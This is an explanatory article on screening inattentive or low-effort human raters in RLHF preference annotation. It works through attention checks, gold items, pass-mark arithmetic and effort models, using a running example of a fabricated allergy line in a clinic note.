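# Detecting inattentive or low-effort raters in preference annotation

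## What does a preference rater do, and what counts as low effort?

In preference annotation, people known as raters or annotators compare two or more responses that an AI system has given to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay raters for this work, often through contractors and online labour platforms, and use the results to train and evaluate their models. Raters differ in how much effort they put in. Some click without reading, while others read the responses but never check whether they are true. Projects therefore screen raters using questions with obvious answers, items whose correct answer the project already knows, records of working time, and statistics on how much raters agree with one another or with their own earlier answers.

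### From a choice to a reward model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a single record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and Z is the label. Z is 1 if the rater prefers y₁ and 0 if the rater prefers y₂.

The running example is an invented case in which software has transcribed a doctor's conversation with a patient and a language model has written two drafts of the clinic note. Draft A is polished and well organised, and includes the line "no known drug allergies", although nobody in the transcript mentions allergies. Draft B is plain and slightly clumsy, but the transcript supports every statement in it. The rater sees the transcript and both drafts and picks one draft. The allergy line is a fluent fabrication, meaning a well-written statement that is false or has no basis in the source it is supposed to report. The patient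 may well have no allergies, but the line is still a fabrication, and the next doctor to prescribe an antibiotic may rely on it.

Developers feed many such choices into a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on selected prompts and responses. They then train a reward model, a second model that learns from the raters' choices to predict which response people will prefer, and that gives each response a score r. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

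P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If nine raters in ten prefer draft B, the best-fitting score for B is about 2.2 higher than the score for A, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Some developers skip the reward model and update the language model directly from the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. In both cases, the label does not show how the rater chose it.

What raters should mean by "better" varies a good deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers, who wrote in 2022 that for "helpful" and "harmless" they mostly let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". Some instructions have required very little fact-checking. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report on the people who graded answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Some of Google's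 guidelines told them to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and said "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

A low-effort rater does less work than the task requires. A Bard rater who looked nothing up may have followed the guidelines exactly. But in the clinic-note example, the instructions ask raters to compare both drafts with the transcript, so a rater who doesn't read the transcript is low-effort.

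### Why raters take short cuts

Checking takes time, and the usual terms of payment give raters little reason to spend it. A rater paid two dollars per comparison earns ten dollars an hour by spending twelve minutes on each, but thirty by spending four. Time limits also encourage raters to rush, even where pay is not per item. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for an AI-training platform says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Raters may also be unpaid for work around the task, such as studying long guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who were unpaid for about 34 percent of their time on the platforms.

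The texts are also long. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper account of a rater whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes to 15 per task. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two of them once takes perhaps four or five minutes, which leaves about ten to check all the names, dates and figures in both. She came to doubt the quality of her work.

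Raters also usually see no consequences from their errors. Companies pool each rater's labels with those of other raters, and often with AI-generated data, before training. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes it nearly impossible to trace the finished model's behaviour back to one rater. They treat this as what economists call moral hazard, because the rater has to make the effort and the company that wants it cannot observe it. They do not assume bad intent, since exhaustion and lack of expertise also produce poor labels.

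Liu and colleagues add the difficulty that preference data usually have no "true label", because two conscientious people may like different answers. That is right for tone, length or structure, but it applies much less to the allergy line, which the transcript either supports or does not. For factual claims, a project could know the correct answer if somebody paid to have them checked.

### Three raters and one pair of drafts

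The random clicker picks a draft without reading either. Over many pairs this person chooses the polished draft about half the time. (Someone who always clicks the left-hand response comes to much the same thing if the project shuffles the order of the responses.)

The non-verifying rater reads both drafts attentively, notices that A is better organised and seems more complete, and chooses A. This rater isn't careless in the ordinary sense, and could give a sensible reason for the choice, perhaps even citing the allergy line as a point in A's favour. But the rater judged the drafts on style and plausibility, without using the transcript. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) argue in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that vague overall ratings encourage raters to put fluency ahead of factuality.

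The careful rater opens the transcript and looks for the basis of each claim. Checking the allergy line is slow because the rater has to establish that something is absent. A search for "allergy" would miss a patient who said that penicillin once gave her a rash, so the rater has to read the whole conversation to be sure that the line is invented before choosing B.

Raters switch between these ways of working, sometimes within an hour. A rater may check the first ten notes of the day and skim the last thirty.

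### A simple model of effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give a compact model of a rater who does not always try. Let p be the probability that a fully committed rater chooses A. On each item the actual rater judges properly with probability θ (theta), and then chooses A with probability p. With probability 1 − θ the rater flips a coin, and chooses A half the time. Adding the two cases gives

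P(choose A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

The parameter θ runs from 0, pure coin-flipping, to 1, full commitment. Subtracting one half from both sides makes its role plainer:

P(choose A) − 1/2 = θ(p − 1/2)

Low effort moves a rater's choices towards fifty-fifty, in proportion to the missing effort. Suppose committed raters, who read the transcript, choose the fabricating draft A 10 percent of the time, so p = 0.1. A rater with effort θ = 0.5 then chooses A 30 percent of the time, and a rater with θ = 0 chooses it 50 percent.

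No θ between 0 and 1 puts the chance of choosing A above 50 percent, yet a rater who likes polished prose and doesn't verify might choose A 85 percent of the time. Fitting that rater requires θ = −0.875, which is meaningless as a probability. If we instead let p stand for the rater's own settled taste and set it at 0.85, θ comes out as 1, which would mean that someone who never opened the transcript was fully committed. Either way, the model cannot represent a rater who is attentive but wrong in a fixed direction. The paper's second version, in which θ multiplies the difference between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, has the same limitation, because a θ between 0 and 1 can move the choice probabilities towards 50 percent but not past it.

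This is hardly a fault in a model designed to work out how to pay people who might otherwise answer at random. But other work on noisy labels makes a similar assumption. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models against two kinds of annotator error. One replaces the label with a random draw, to represent fatigue or inattention. The other, called "systematic shift", moves the label one step up or down the scale with equal probability, so even the systematic error favors neither direction.

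The effort model also assumes a single θ for all items, which is doubtful when notes differ greatly in length. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that most methods for handling noise assume uniform error rates, although errors in preference data typically depend on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement.

### Which errors cancel

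If eleven raters with θ = 0.5 each wrongly choose draft A 30 percent of the time, and they err independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 8 percent of the time. With a hundred such raters, it is almost never wrong. If eleven non-verifying raters instead each choose A 85 percent of the time, pooling their votes raises that to more than 99 percent. Where a pair has only one label, the pooling happens inside the reward model, which learns what many similar pairs have in common, and this can include the raters' shared taste for polish.

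The scores show the same split. With p = 0.1 and full commitment, B scores 2.2 above A. Halving θ shrinks B's lead to about 0.85. With only non-verifying raters, A leads by 1.7. When they are mixed with careful raters, A overtakes B once the non-verifying share passes about 53 percent, and collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't prevent this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a general argument, without measurements, that independent errors centred on the true preference act as extra noise, whose effect shrinks as data accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater works alone. Raters can produce such a shift without copying each other or sharing a chat group if they find the same thing attractive.

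A simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) shows a learning system behaving this way. Reidsma and Carletta generated artificial data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels, trained a small neural network on the corrupted version, and tested it against both versions. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network largely ignored them and scored better on the true labels than on the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score on the corrupted test data could then overstate its real performance, because it was making the same mistake as the coders. The task had one feature and five labels, so it was much simpler than comparing clinic notes, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

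Random errors do not simply cancel out. On close pairs, halving θ roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same confidence. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage by corrupting preference labels at controlled rates and training a small language model on them, for summarisation and for dialogue. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels reduced the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. A coin-flipper is right half the time, so if all other raters were faultless, more than 80 percent of labels would have to be coin flips to push the noise rate above 40 percent. But Gao and colleagues cite noise rates of 19 to 37 percent for crowdworkers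 on one benchmark, and with that much noise already present, far fewer coin flips would be needed.

They also found that three types of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, and concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not its type. That conclusion does not extend to non-verifying raters, because none of the three types favours a feature of the text. The closest type adds a random error from the same distribution to each response's score, so any average error cancels out when the two scores are compared.

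There is some evidence that unreliable ratings tend to err in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, giving scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Inconsistency is not the same as low effort, so the finding is not direct evidence about polished fabrications, but it is a reason not to assume by default that unreliable raters answer at random.

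### Sensitivity and false exclusion

Two measures describe how well a check sorts raters. Sensitivity is the share of bad raters it flags, and the false exclusion rate is the share of careful raters it removes.

In a hypothetical project with 100 raters, 10 click at random, 30 are non-verifying raters who never open the transcript, and 60 are careful. A check flags 9 of the random clickers, none of the non-verifying raters and 3 of the careful ones, and the project removes everyone flagged. The false exclusion rate is 3 in 60, or 5 percent. The sensitivity is 9 in 10, or 90 percent, if only random clickers count as bad raters. It falls to 9 in 40, or 22.5 percent, if non-verifying raters count too, and all 30 of them, who are likely to approve the invented allergy line, remain among the 88 raters left. Interpreting a sensitivity figure therefore requires knowing which raters were counted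 as bad. A stricter pass mark will usually raise both rates, because it catches more random clickers but also removes more careful raters.

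## What do attention checks measure?

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it can answer correctly. Projects include a few among the real items to find raters who answer without reading, such as those who click at random.

### Four kinds of check

An instructed-response item contains an instruction to give a particular answer. For example, the middle of one draft might include the sentence "This is a check, please select Response 2." Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the documentation of an annotation tool, has an equivalent for sentiment labelling: "Please select 'Positive' for this item to verify you are reading carefully." The rater only has to notice the sentence and obey it. How much reading that takes depends on the sentence's position. A rater can catch it at a glance if it is the opening line, while catching it near the end of a 500-word response at least shows that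 the rater got that far.

In a mismatched pair, one response answers a different prompt. For example, the prompt might contain a transcript about a patient's sore knee, while draft A is a note about the knee and draft B is a recipe for lentil soup. To spot the mismatch, the rater has to notice what the prompt and both responses are about. This works as an attention check only if the mismatch is obvious. If draft B is a note about another patient's sore knee, the rater has to read the transcript to spot the mismatch, which makes the item much harder.

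A comprehension question is about the instructions or the material. Raters might see "Which document should you compare the drafts with?" before they start work, or "Which draft mentions allergies?" after they judge a pair. To answer correctly, they must have understood the text or be willing to look back at it. A rater who reads both drafts but doesn't check them against the document will still correctly answer "draft A", because they have just read the invented line about allergies there.

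An open-ended check asks for a sentence or two in the rater's own words. Moss, Litman and Robinson sometimes ask people to describe the last thing they cooked and where they cooked it (*Data Quality Solutions*, a chapter published by CloudResearch, which recruits and screens participants for online studies). In preference annotation, the obvious question is why the rater chose that draft. Asking it exposes stock replies such as "NICE" and text copied from elsewhere. But "Draft A is more complete because it records the patient's allergies" would pass, because it is relevant, specific and well written.

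None of these checks requires the rater to verify a fact, and the usual advice on writing them practically rules it out. Moss and colleagues say each check should have one clear answer, be easy for anyone paying attention, and not depend on memory, general knowledge or reasoning. They reject a question about the film *Titanic* "starring Brad Pitt", for example, because spotting the trick requires knowing who was in it. The advice is sensible, since a check that careful people fail will screen them out. But it also excludes asking whether the transcript supports the allergy line, which is slow to check, so a rater who doesn't verify facts will pass a well-made attention check.

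### The chance of passing by guessing

Suppose a project sets three checks and excludes a rater after two failures. A random clicker stays in by getting at least two right. If each check has k answer options, the chance of getting one right is p = 1/k, and

P(pass) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways of getting exactly two right, and the second covers getting all three. With five options the result is 0.104, so about one in ten raters who click at random passes. With two options it is one half.

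Preference annotation often has just two options, so a rule that works tolerably on a five-point survey scale lets through half of the people it was meant to stop. The table gives the chance of passing under several rules. Its last column is for a rater who reads half the items and clicks at random on the rest (θ = 0.5 in the effort model). This rater passes a single two-option check 75 percent of the time.

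| Rule | Random clicker, five options | Random clicker, three options | Random clicker, two options | Reads half the items, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 checks, one failure allowed | 10% | 26% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 checks, no failure allowed | 0.8% | 4% | 12.5% | 42% |
| 6 checks, one failure allowed | 0.2% | 2% | 11% | 53% |
| 10 checks, one failure allowed | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 1% | 24% |

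It takes six attention checks in a task with two options to match the effectiveness of three checks in a task with five. Raters who skim only part of the time are much harder to exclude, and even ten checks miss a quarter of them.

Raters who always click the same side can pass a set of three two-way checks, because the correct answers cannot be split evenly between left and right. If the correct answers are right, left, right, someone who always clicks right gets two of the three correct and passes every time. With six checks, three on each side, the same person fails three and is excluded.

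A project can add answer options instead of adding checks. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An instruction to select "B is slightly better" then has five possible answers. Adding options helps less with mismatched pairs, because a project could hardly exclude someone for rating the knee note only slightly better than the soup recipe.

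### What projects do in practice

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people judge whether Reddit posts expressed psychological distress. Each person received 30 posts, including three instructed items, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed two. The severity question had three answers (none, mild, and moderate or worse), so someone clicking at random had a 26 percent chance of passing if the instructions concerned that question.

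There was also a practice round of ten posts that the research team had already labelled with high confidence. Participants who disagreed with the team on more than three could not continue. Someone guessing among three labels would get through about 2 percent of the time, so the practice round was much the stronger barrier. But it came only once, at the start. A participant who concentrated for ten posts and then stopped reading faced only the three instructed items. (The practice posts are closer to gold items than to attention checks, because labelling them takes judgement.)

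*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked individual comparisons instead of using a few separate test items. Its 12 annotators, all students or researchers, compared pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and could choose A, B or a tie. For each comparison, annotators also had to identify which version showed the advertisement earlier. For records that passed this check, the researchers compared the advertisement text the annotator had submitted with the actual sentence, and required a similarity score above 0.8. A second round of annotation replaced the records that failed.

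An annotator clicking at random would get the position question right a third of the time, but would be unlikely to guess a whole sentence. The procedure therefore tests reading much more strictly than an instructed item does, and it covers every comparison. It doesn't test whether annotators can judge truth, since they can find and copy an advertiser's claim perfectly without knowing whether it is accurate.

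The example settings in Potato's documentation insert one check every ten items, warn the rater after two failures and block them after five. On a task with two options, a random clicker fails half the checks on average, and so labels about 100 items before being blocked. By default, the tool keeps the labels that a blocked rater has already completed. Because the limit is based on the number of failures rather than the failure rate, a careful rater who slips occasionally will also reach it, given enough items.

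It is harder to tell how many projects use any of these methods. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers. They counted a task as having quality control if the paper described attention checks, gold or repeated questions, or the removal of bad annotators or annotations. Papers reported such measures for 28.1 percent of tasks in 2018–2021 and 23.9 percent in 2022–2025.

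The fall may reflect a change in who does the tasks rather than less care by researchers. Over the same period, the share of tasks done by crowdworkers dropped from 47 to 25 percent, and researchers may see less need to test students or experts they have hired themselves. Among papers that used crowdworkers, the figures are much higher, at 72 percent for work on social topics and 62.5 percent for the rest. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) likewise calls embedded gold items or attention checks "a fairly common practice".

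All these percentages are rough. Pairs of human coders who applied the quality-control category to a sample of papers agreed 66 percent of the time, which was not much better than chance given how common each answer was. The language model did better when compared with the final agreed labels. A paper that mentions no checks may still have used some. Only about one task in eight involved preferences or other comparisons, and the review covers published research, so it provides little information about the contractors who supply preference data to AI companies.

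A paper may mention its checks but omit details readers need to judge them. Ramírez and colleagues want researchers to report how they selected gold items, how often the items appeared and what threshold they used to remove people. For attention checks, it would also help to report the number of answer options, because readers can't work out how many random clickers passed without it.

### How well do checks separate careless from careful people?

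Survey researchers have tried to find out what attention checks measure by comparing people who fail them with people who pass, using another question whose true answer is roughly known. Moss and colleagues describe a study of about 2,000 people on three online platforms. It used five checks to which a truthful "yes" was impossible or almost impossible, such as whether the person had recently seen live music at Shea Stadium, which was demolished years earlier. Depending on the platform, 18 to 32 percent of respondents failed at least two.

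Elsewhere in the survey, 38 to 61 percent of people who had failed two or more checks said they had been scuba diving in the past year, compared with 3 to 5 percent of everyone else. The figure for the US population is about 1 percent.

The gap is large partly because the checks and the scuba question both detect a habit of saying yes. A respondent who skims the survey and ticks "no" or "none of these" throughout passes all five checks and gives believable answers about scuba diving. Raters choosing between two drafts have no "yes" to overuse, so the result does not apply directly to preference annotation. The evidence also comes from a company with an interest in screening, and the underlying study is an unpublished manuscript about a tool for preventing survey fraud.

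The same data give some idea of how often honest people fail a check. For the two smaller platforms, the published percentages are precise enough to work out the counts. Of 867 respondents, 622 failed no check, 70 failed exactly one and 175 failed two or more. The survey asked about scuba diving, owning a Tesla and being vegetarian, and about 7 percent of the population should report at least one of these. In the survey, 8 percent of respondents with no failures reported at least one, compared with 30 percent of those with one failure and 69 percent of those with two or more.

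The 70 people who failed exactly one check thus seem to be a mix of honest and unreliable respondents. If we treat those who failed none as honest and those who failed two or more as unreliable, about two thirds of the 70 were honest. They make up roughly 7 percent of all honest respondents, which means honest respondents fail each check around 1.4 percent of the time.

Suppose careful raters slip at the same rate on six two-way checks, and that their slips are independent. Excluding people after one failure would remove about 8 percent of the careful raters and let through under 2 percent of the random clickers. Excluding people after two failures would remove about 0.3 percent of the careful raters and let through 11 percent of the random clickers. Moss and colleagues recommend the more lenient rule for most studies, with four or five checks and one open-ended question in a survey of 10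 to 15 minutes. They recommend removing people after one failure when a study estimates how common something rare is, because even a few false answers can outnumber the true ones.

A failed check does not always mean inattention. Moss and colleagues cite research in which some participants failed checks on purpose because they resented them. Others thought more carefully about the tasks that followed, so their work just after a check may be better than usual.

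The chapter's best example of combining different types of check concerns a survey in which people reported drinking bleach and other dangerous cleaning practices to prevent COVID-19. When researchers tried to replicate it, 15 percent of participants reported such practices. Removing those who failed the quality checks reduced this to about 1 percent. The researchers then asked the remaining people to describe what had happened, and none described the dangerous practices in the survey; one person who had reported inhaling the vapours of household cleaners, for example, had been mopping a floor.

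These participants passed the checks but answered incorrectly because they had misread the question. The open-ended follow-up identified them because their descriptions contradicted their answers. A rater who preferred draft A without verifying its content would give a reason consistent with that choice, so this kind of follow-up would miss the invented allergy line.

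## How do gold items work, and how many are needed?

A gold item looks like any other item, but the project already has the correct answer and uses it to score the rater. It requires the same kind of judgement as the real work, while an attention check only requires reading. In the clinic-note project, a gold item might be a transcript with two draft notes that a doctor has already checked line by line against what the patient said.

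### From known answers to a decision

The project first collects some items and establishes their correct answers, usually by asking its own staff or outside experts to label them. It then mixes these gold items among the real ones, unmarked and in the same layout. Each time a rater completes a gold item, the software compares the rater's choice with the known answer and updates the rater's score, normally the percentage correct. The project also sets a pass mark and decides the consequences for raters who fall below it, such as a warning, a withheld bonus or removal.

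*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) gives a typical example. Crowdworkers judged references from Wikidata, a public database, in sets of six. Each set included two gold references that the researchers had already labelled by hand, and they marked a worker's contributions for rejection if the worker's answers did not match these labels. They drew the gold references at random from the material they wanted workers to judge. For each language they set aside 45 of 385 references as gold, after estimating the largest number of tasks one worker was likely to do. At two per set, a worker could complete 22 sets before a gold reference had to repeat. The drawback was that a third of all judgements went on references the researchers had already labelled.

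Projects can also use gold items before the real work starts. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes using them in qualification tests, which should cover the different kinds of question in the task, and in training, where workers get feedback on their answers.

*Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) combined a qualification test with gold items during the work. Of 346 people who took the test, 145 passed and annotated at least one abstract. The researchers later blocked only one of them for repeatedly doing badly on the gold items. That worker had annotated 24 abstracts with an average F-measure of 0.62 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly marked disease names).

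The average across workers was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.130, so the blocked worker was only about one standard deviation below average. Some of the others probably did as badly. One likely reason they were not blocked is that 65 of the 145 workers completed ten abstracts or fewer, which leaves little time to build up a record. Whenever gold items are spread thinly through a long task, a rater may leave before seeing enough of them.

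### A pass mark of eight out of ten

Suppose each rater gets ten gold items and needs eight correct answers to pass. If a rater answers each one correctly with probability q, and the answers are independent, the number correct follows a binomial distribution, and

P(pass) = 45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰

As in the calculation for attention checks, each term covers one passing score, here eight, nine and ten.

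Careful raters make occasional mistakes, so we set q = 0.95 for them, which gives a pass rate of about 99 percent. A random clicker has q = 0.5 and passes about 5 percent of the time. A half-effort rater (θ = 0.5 in the effort model) has q = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725 and passes about 45 percent of the time.

| Gold items and pass mark | Careful rater | Half-effort rater | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
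| 2 items, both correct | 90% | 53% | 25% |
| 10 items, at least 8 correct | 99% | 45% | 5% |
| 20 items, at least 17 correct | 98% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40 items, at least 35 correct | 99% | 2% | below 0.1% |

Two gold items are too few. If raters must get both right, the test excludes one careful rater in ten and lets through a quarter of the random clickers. Allowing one mistake would keep nearly all the careful raters, but 75 percent of the random clickers would pass. Ten items are enough to screen out random clickers, but it takes roughly 40 to exclude nearly all the half-effort raters without losing many careful ones.

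Scores from short tests are also imprecise. If a rater gets eight out of ten right, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 49 to 94 percent, so they could be guessing between two options or be very good. With 80 out of 100, the interval is 71 to 87 percent. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) makes the same point about a worker with an estimated error rate of one third, who may have been unlucky with one task. It also notes that a requester who fires many good workers gets a bad reputation and then finds it harder to attract others.

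All of this assumes that the known answers are right. If one of the ten is wrong, a careful rater will usually disagree with it and lose the point, which raises the chance of wrongly excluding that rater from about 1 percent to 7 percent.

### Pairs without a right answer

Many preference pairs have no right answer, so they can't be used as gold items. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions (their name for gold items), reproduce two responses to the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" Both describe simple platforms in ancient times, canopies in the Middle Ages and adjustable beds more recently, so a careful rater could reasonably choose either.

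A pair that careful raters disagree on makes a very poor gold item. Suppose 60 percent of careful raters would choose the first response, and the project treats that as the correct answer. On items like this, a careful rater scores 60 percent on average, and someone clicking at random scores 50 percent. Telling them apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction takes about 270 items. When careful raters get 95 percent of the items right, ten items distinguish them from random clickers almost as reliably.

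The problem is worse if an expert simply re-labels a sample of the rater's ordinary work, because the expert's choice on a close pair is also partly a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how often the two will agree. If a committed rater chooses response A with probability p, and the expert chooses it with probability pₑ, then

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2θ(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

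On a clear pair, where p and pₑ are both 0.95, a fully committed rater agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time. On a close pair, where both are 0.6, the same rater agrees 52 percent of the time. A rater who clicks at random agrees 50 percent of the time on both kinds of pair.

They also used estimated preference probabilities for four datasets to calculate the lowest error that any test based on inspecting ordinary labels could achieve. Reducing the error to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 inspected labels on three of the datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would thus need to inspect several hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

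Gold items avoid most of this expense because the project team can choose clear pairs and reuse them for every rater. However, the score only measures how the rater performs on clear pairs.

### Rules of thumb for the number

The best-known rule sets the number of gold items at about the square root of the number of items a worker answers. It comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013), which studied people estimating quantities such as prices. Some people consistently guess too high and others too low. Gold items reveal each person's bias, so the project can subtract it from their other answers.

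If each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

A larger k improves the correction, which lowers the numerator, but it leaves fewer answers on the real items, which lowers the denominator. The error is smallest when k is close to √ℓ, which means 9 gold items out of 100 or 31 out of 1,000. If workers differ in how erratic they are as well as in their bias, the best number out of 1,000 rises to about 52. The theory closely matched results on simulated data and two real datasets, in which 155 students estimated the prices of household goods and 386 people predicted the results of American football games.

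*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square-root rule as general guidance on gold questions. The rule is only a rough guide for preference annotation, because Liu, Steyvers and Ihler wanted to correct every rater's numerical estimates, whereas people running preference projects usually want to decide which raters to keep. For 1,000 pairs, the rule gives 31 items, which is within the range the binomial table suggests for catching half-effort raters, but this is largely a coincidence.

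The same paper describes a method that needs fewer gold items because it estimates the workers' biases and the true answers together, using all the workers' answers. In the simplest case, the best number of gold items is about ℓ/√N, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and N is the number of real items in the project. With 1,000 answers per worker and 10,000 real items, that is 10 gold items instead of 31.

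This saving depends on treating agreement with other workers as a sign of accuracy. According to the paper, the method may do badly if its assumptions about the workers are wrong. They would be wrong if most workers preferred polished drafts, because a rater who opened the transcript and chose the plain draft would look unreliable.

For preference data, Liu and colleagues suggest "a few tens or up to a hundred" gold items, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. This fits the binomial figures and the advice in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that a few gold questions in a large batch are of little benefit.

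Finding out what kinds of mistakes a rater makes also requires more gold items. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (2018) estimates each worker's accuracy separately for different types of task, so it gives every worker the same number of gold tasks of each type. A preference project might distinguish between pairs where the better-written draft is also the accurate one and pairs where the better-written draft contains an invented claim.

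Suppose a test has eight gold items of the first type and two of the second. A non-verifying rater gets 95 percent of the first type right, but only 15 percent of the second. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, this rater passes about 74 percent of the time, because good results on the first type make up for poor results on the second. Separate pass marks for each type would prevent that, but two items are too few to judge anyone on. Ten of each type would be more reasonable, though that doubles the length of the test.

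### Raters who adjust their effort

A rater who is working for a bonus may adjust their effort to the design of the test, whereas this section has so far assumed that each rater's accuracy is fixed. Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which the company first sets the base pay, the bonus and the pass mark, and the rater then decides how hard to work. They assume that raters dislike risk and that each additional bit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

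If a rater's accuracy is fixed and above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But at the same pass mark, a longer test also lets raters put in less effort without raising their risk of failing. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and a rater wants to be about 99 percent sure of passing. With ten gold items, the rater needs 95 percent accuracy, which takes full effort if that is the rater's best. With 100 items, 88 percent accuracy is enough, and with 1,000 items, 83 percent is enough. In the effort model, θ falls from 1 to about 0.84 and then 0.73.

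To prevent this, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the level of work it wants as the number of gold items grows. A rater working at exactly that level will then be close enough to the mark to fail occasionally. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best design of this kind, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Since raters at the desired level nearly always pass, this variance is roughly their chance of failing.

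That improvement is slow, since going from 10 gold items to 100 divides the figure by only about 4.5. If it shrank exponentially, a 20 percent chance of failing with 10 items would fall to about one in ten million with 100. The result describes how quickly the variance falls when there are many gold items, so a project can't use it to predict the failure rate with, say, 30. Liu and colleagues also show that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate in every case their assumptions allow.

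A bonus that rises steadily with the score does better in theory. Liu and colleagues find in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no other form of payment makes it shrink at a faster rate. One drawback, according to the paper on golden questions, is that such a bonus gives the company less control over how much effort the rater makes.

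Both results concern effort that affects the gold score. If a rater can earn the full bonus by reading two drafts and choosing the better-written one, they have no financial reason to open the transcript, however the bonus is calculated.

### Choosing gold items by certainty

Finding dozens of clear pairs by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues propose using an existing reward model to search for them. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the model's scores for a pair into P̂, the estimated probability that people will prefer the first response. The certainty of the pair is

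c = |P̂ − 1/2|

c is 0 when the two scores are equal and 0.4 when P̂ is 0.9. The project ranks all its pairs by c and takes the top ones as candidates, with the reward model's choice as the presumed answer. Human experts can then review the candidates and discard unsuitable ones.

This procedure satisfies two conditions that Liu and colleagues derive from their model. Gold items should have answers that are certain, because otherwise an unusual opinion looks the same as a careless click. They should also resemble the rest of the work, or raters will recognize them and work carefully only on those. Pairs taken from the project's own data already have the right format.

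One test of whether certainty identifies clear pairs compared a Skywork reward model's choices with the recorded ones on six datasets. On most datasets, the two matched more than 90 percent of the time among the most certain tenth of pairs, and less often across all pairs. Two other reward models gave similar results.

Some features of the test made a match more likely. Liu and colleagues limited PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to pairs in which one response was safe and the other was not, and they dropped ties from another dataset. The preferences in a third dataset, UltraFeedback, came from the language model GPT-4, so a match there doesn't show agreement with people.

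Even at 90 percent, up to one in ten of the reward model's answers may be wrong or open to dispute. In the earlier calculation, one wrong answer in a set of ten raised false exclusions from 1 percent to 7 percent, so the experts' review is important.

### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues then tested their gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person compared nine pairs of responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and chose the safer one in each pair, meaning the one less likely to harm or offend. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. The other seven, also picked to have fairly clear answers, measured the quality of the person's ordinary work.

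For 45 participants, the gold items were the two most certain pairs in the test set, each with an estimated probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, making them instructed-response items. Everyone received £1, and those who got both gold items right received another 50p. Participants were told in the task description that the bonus depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions.

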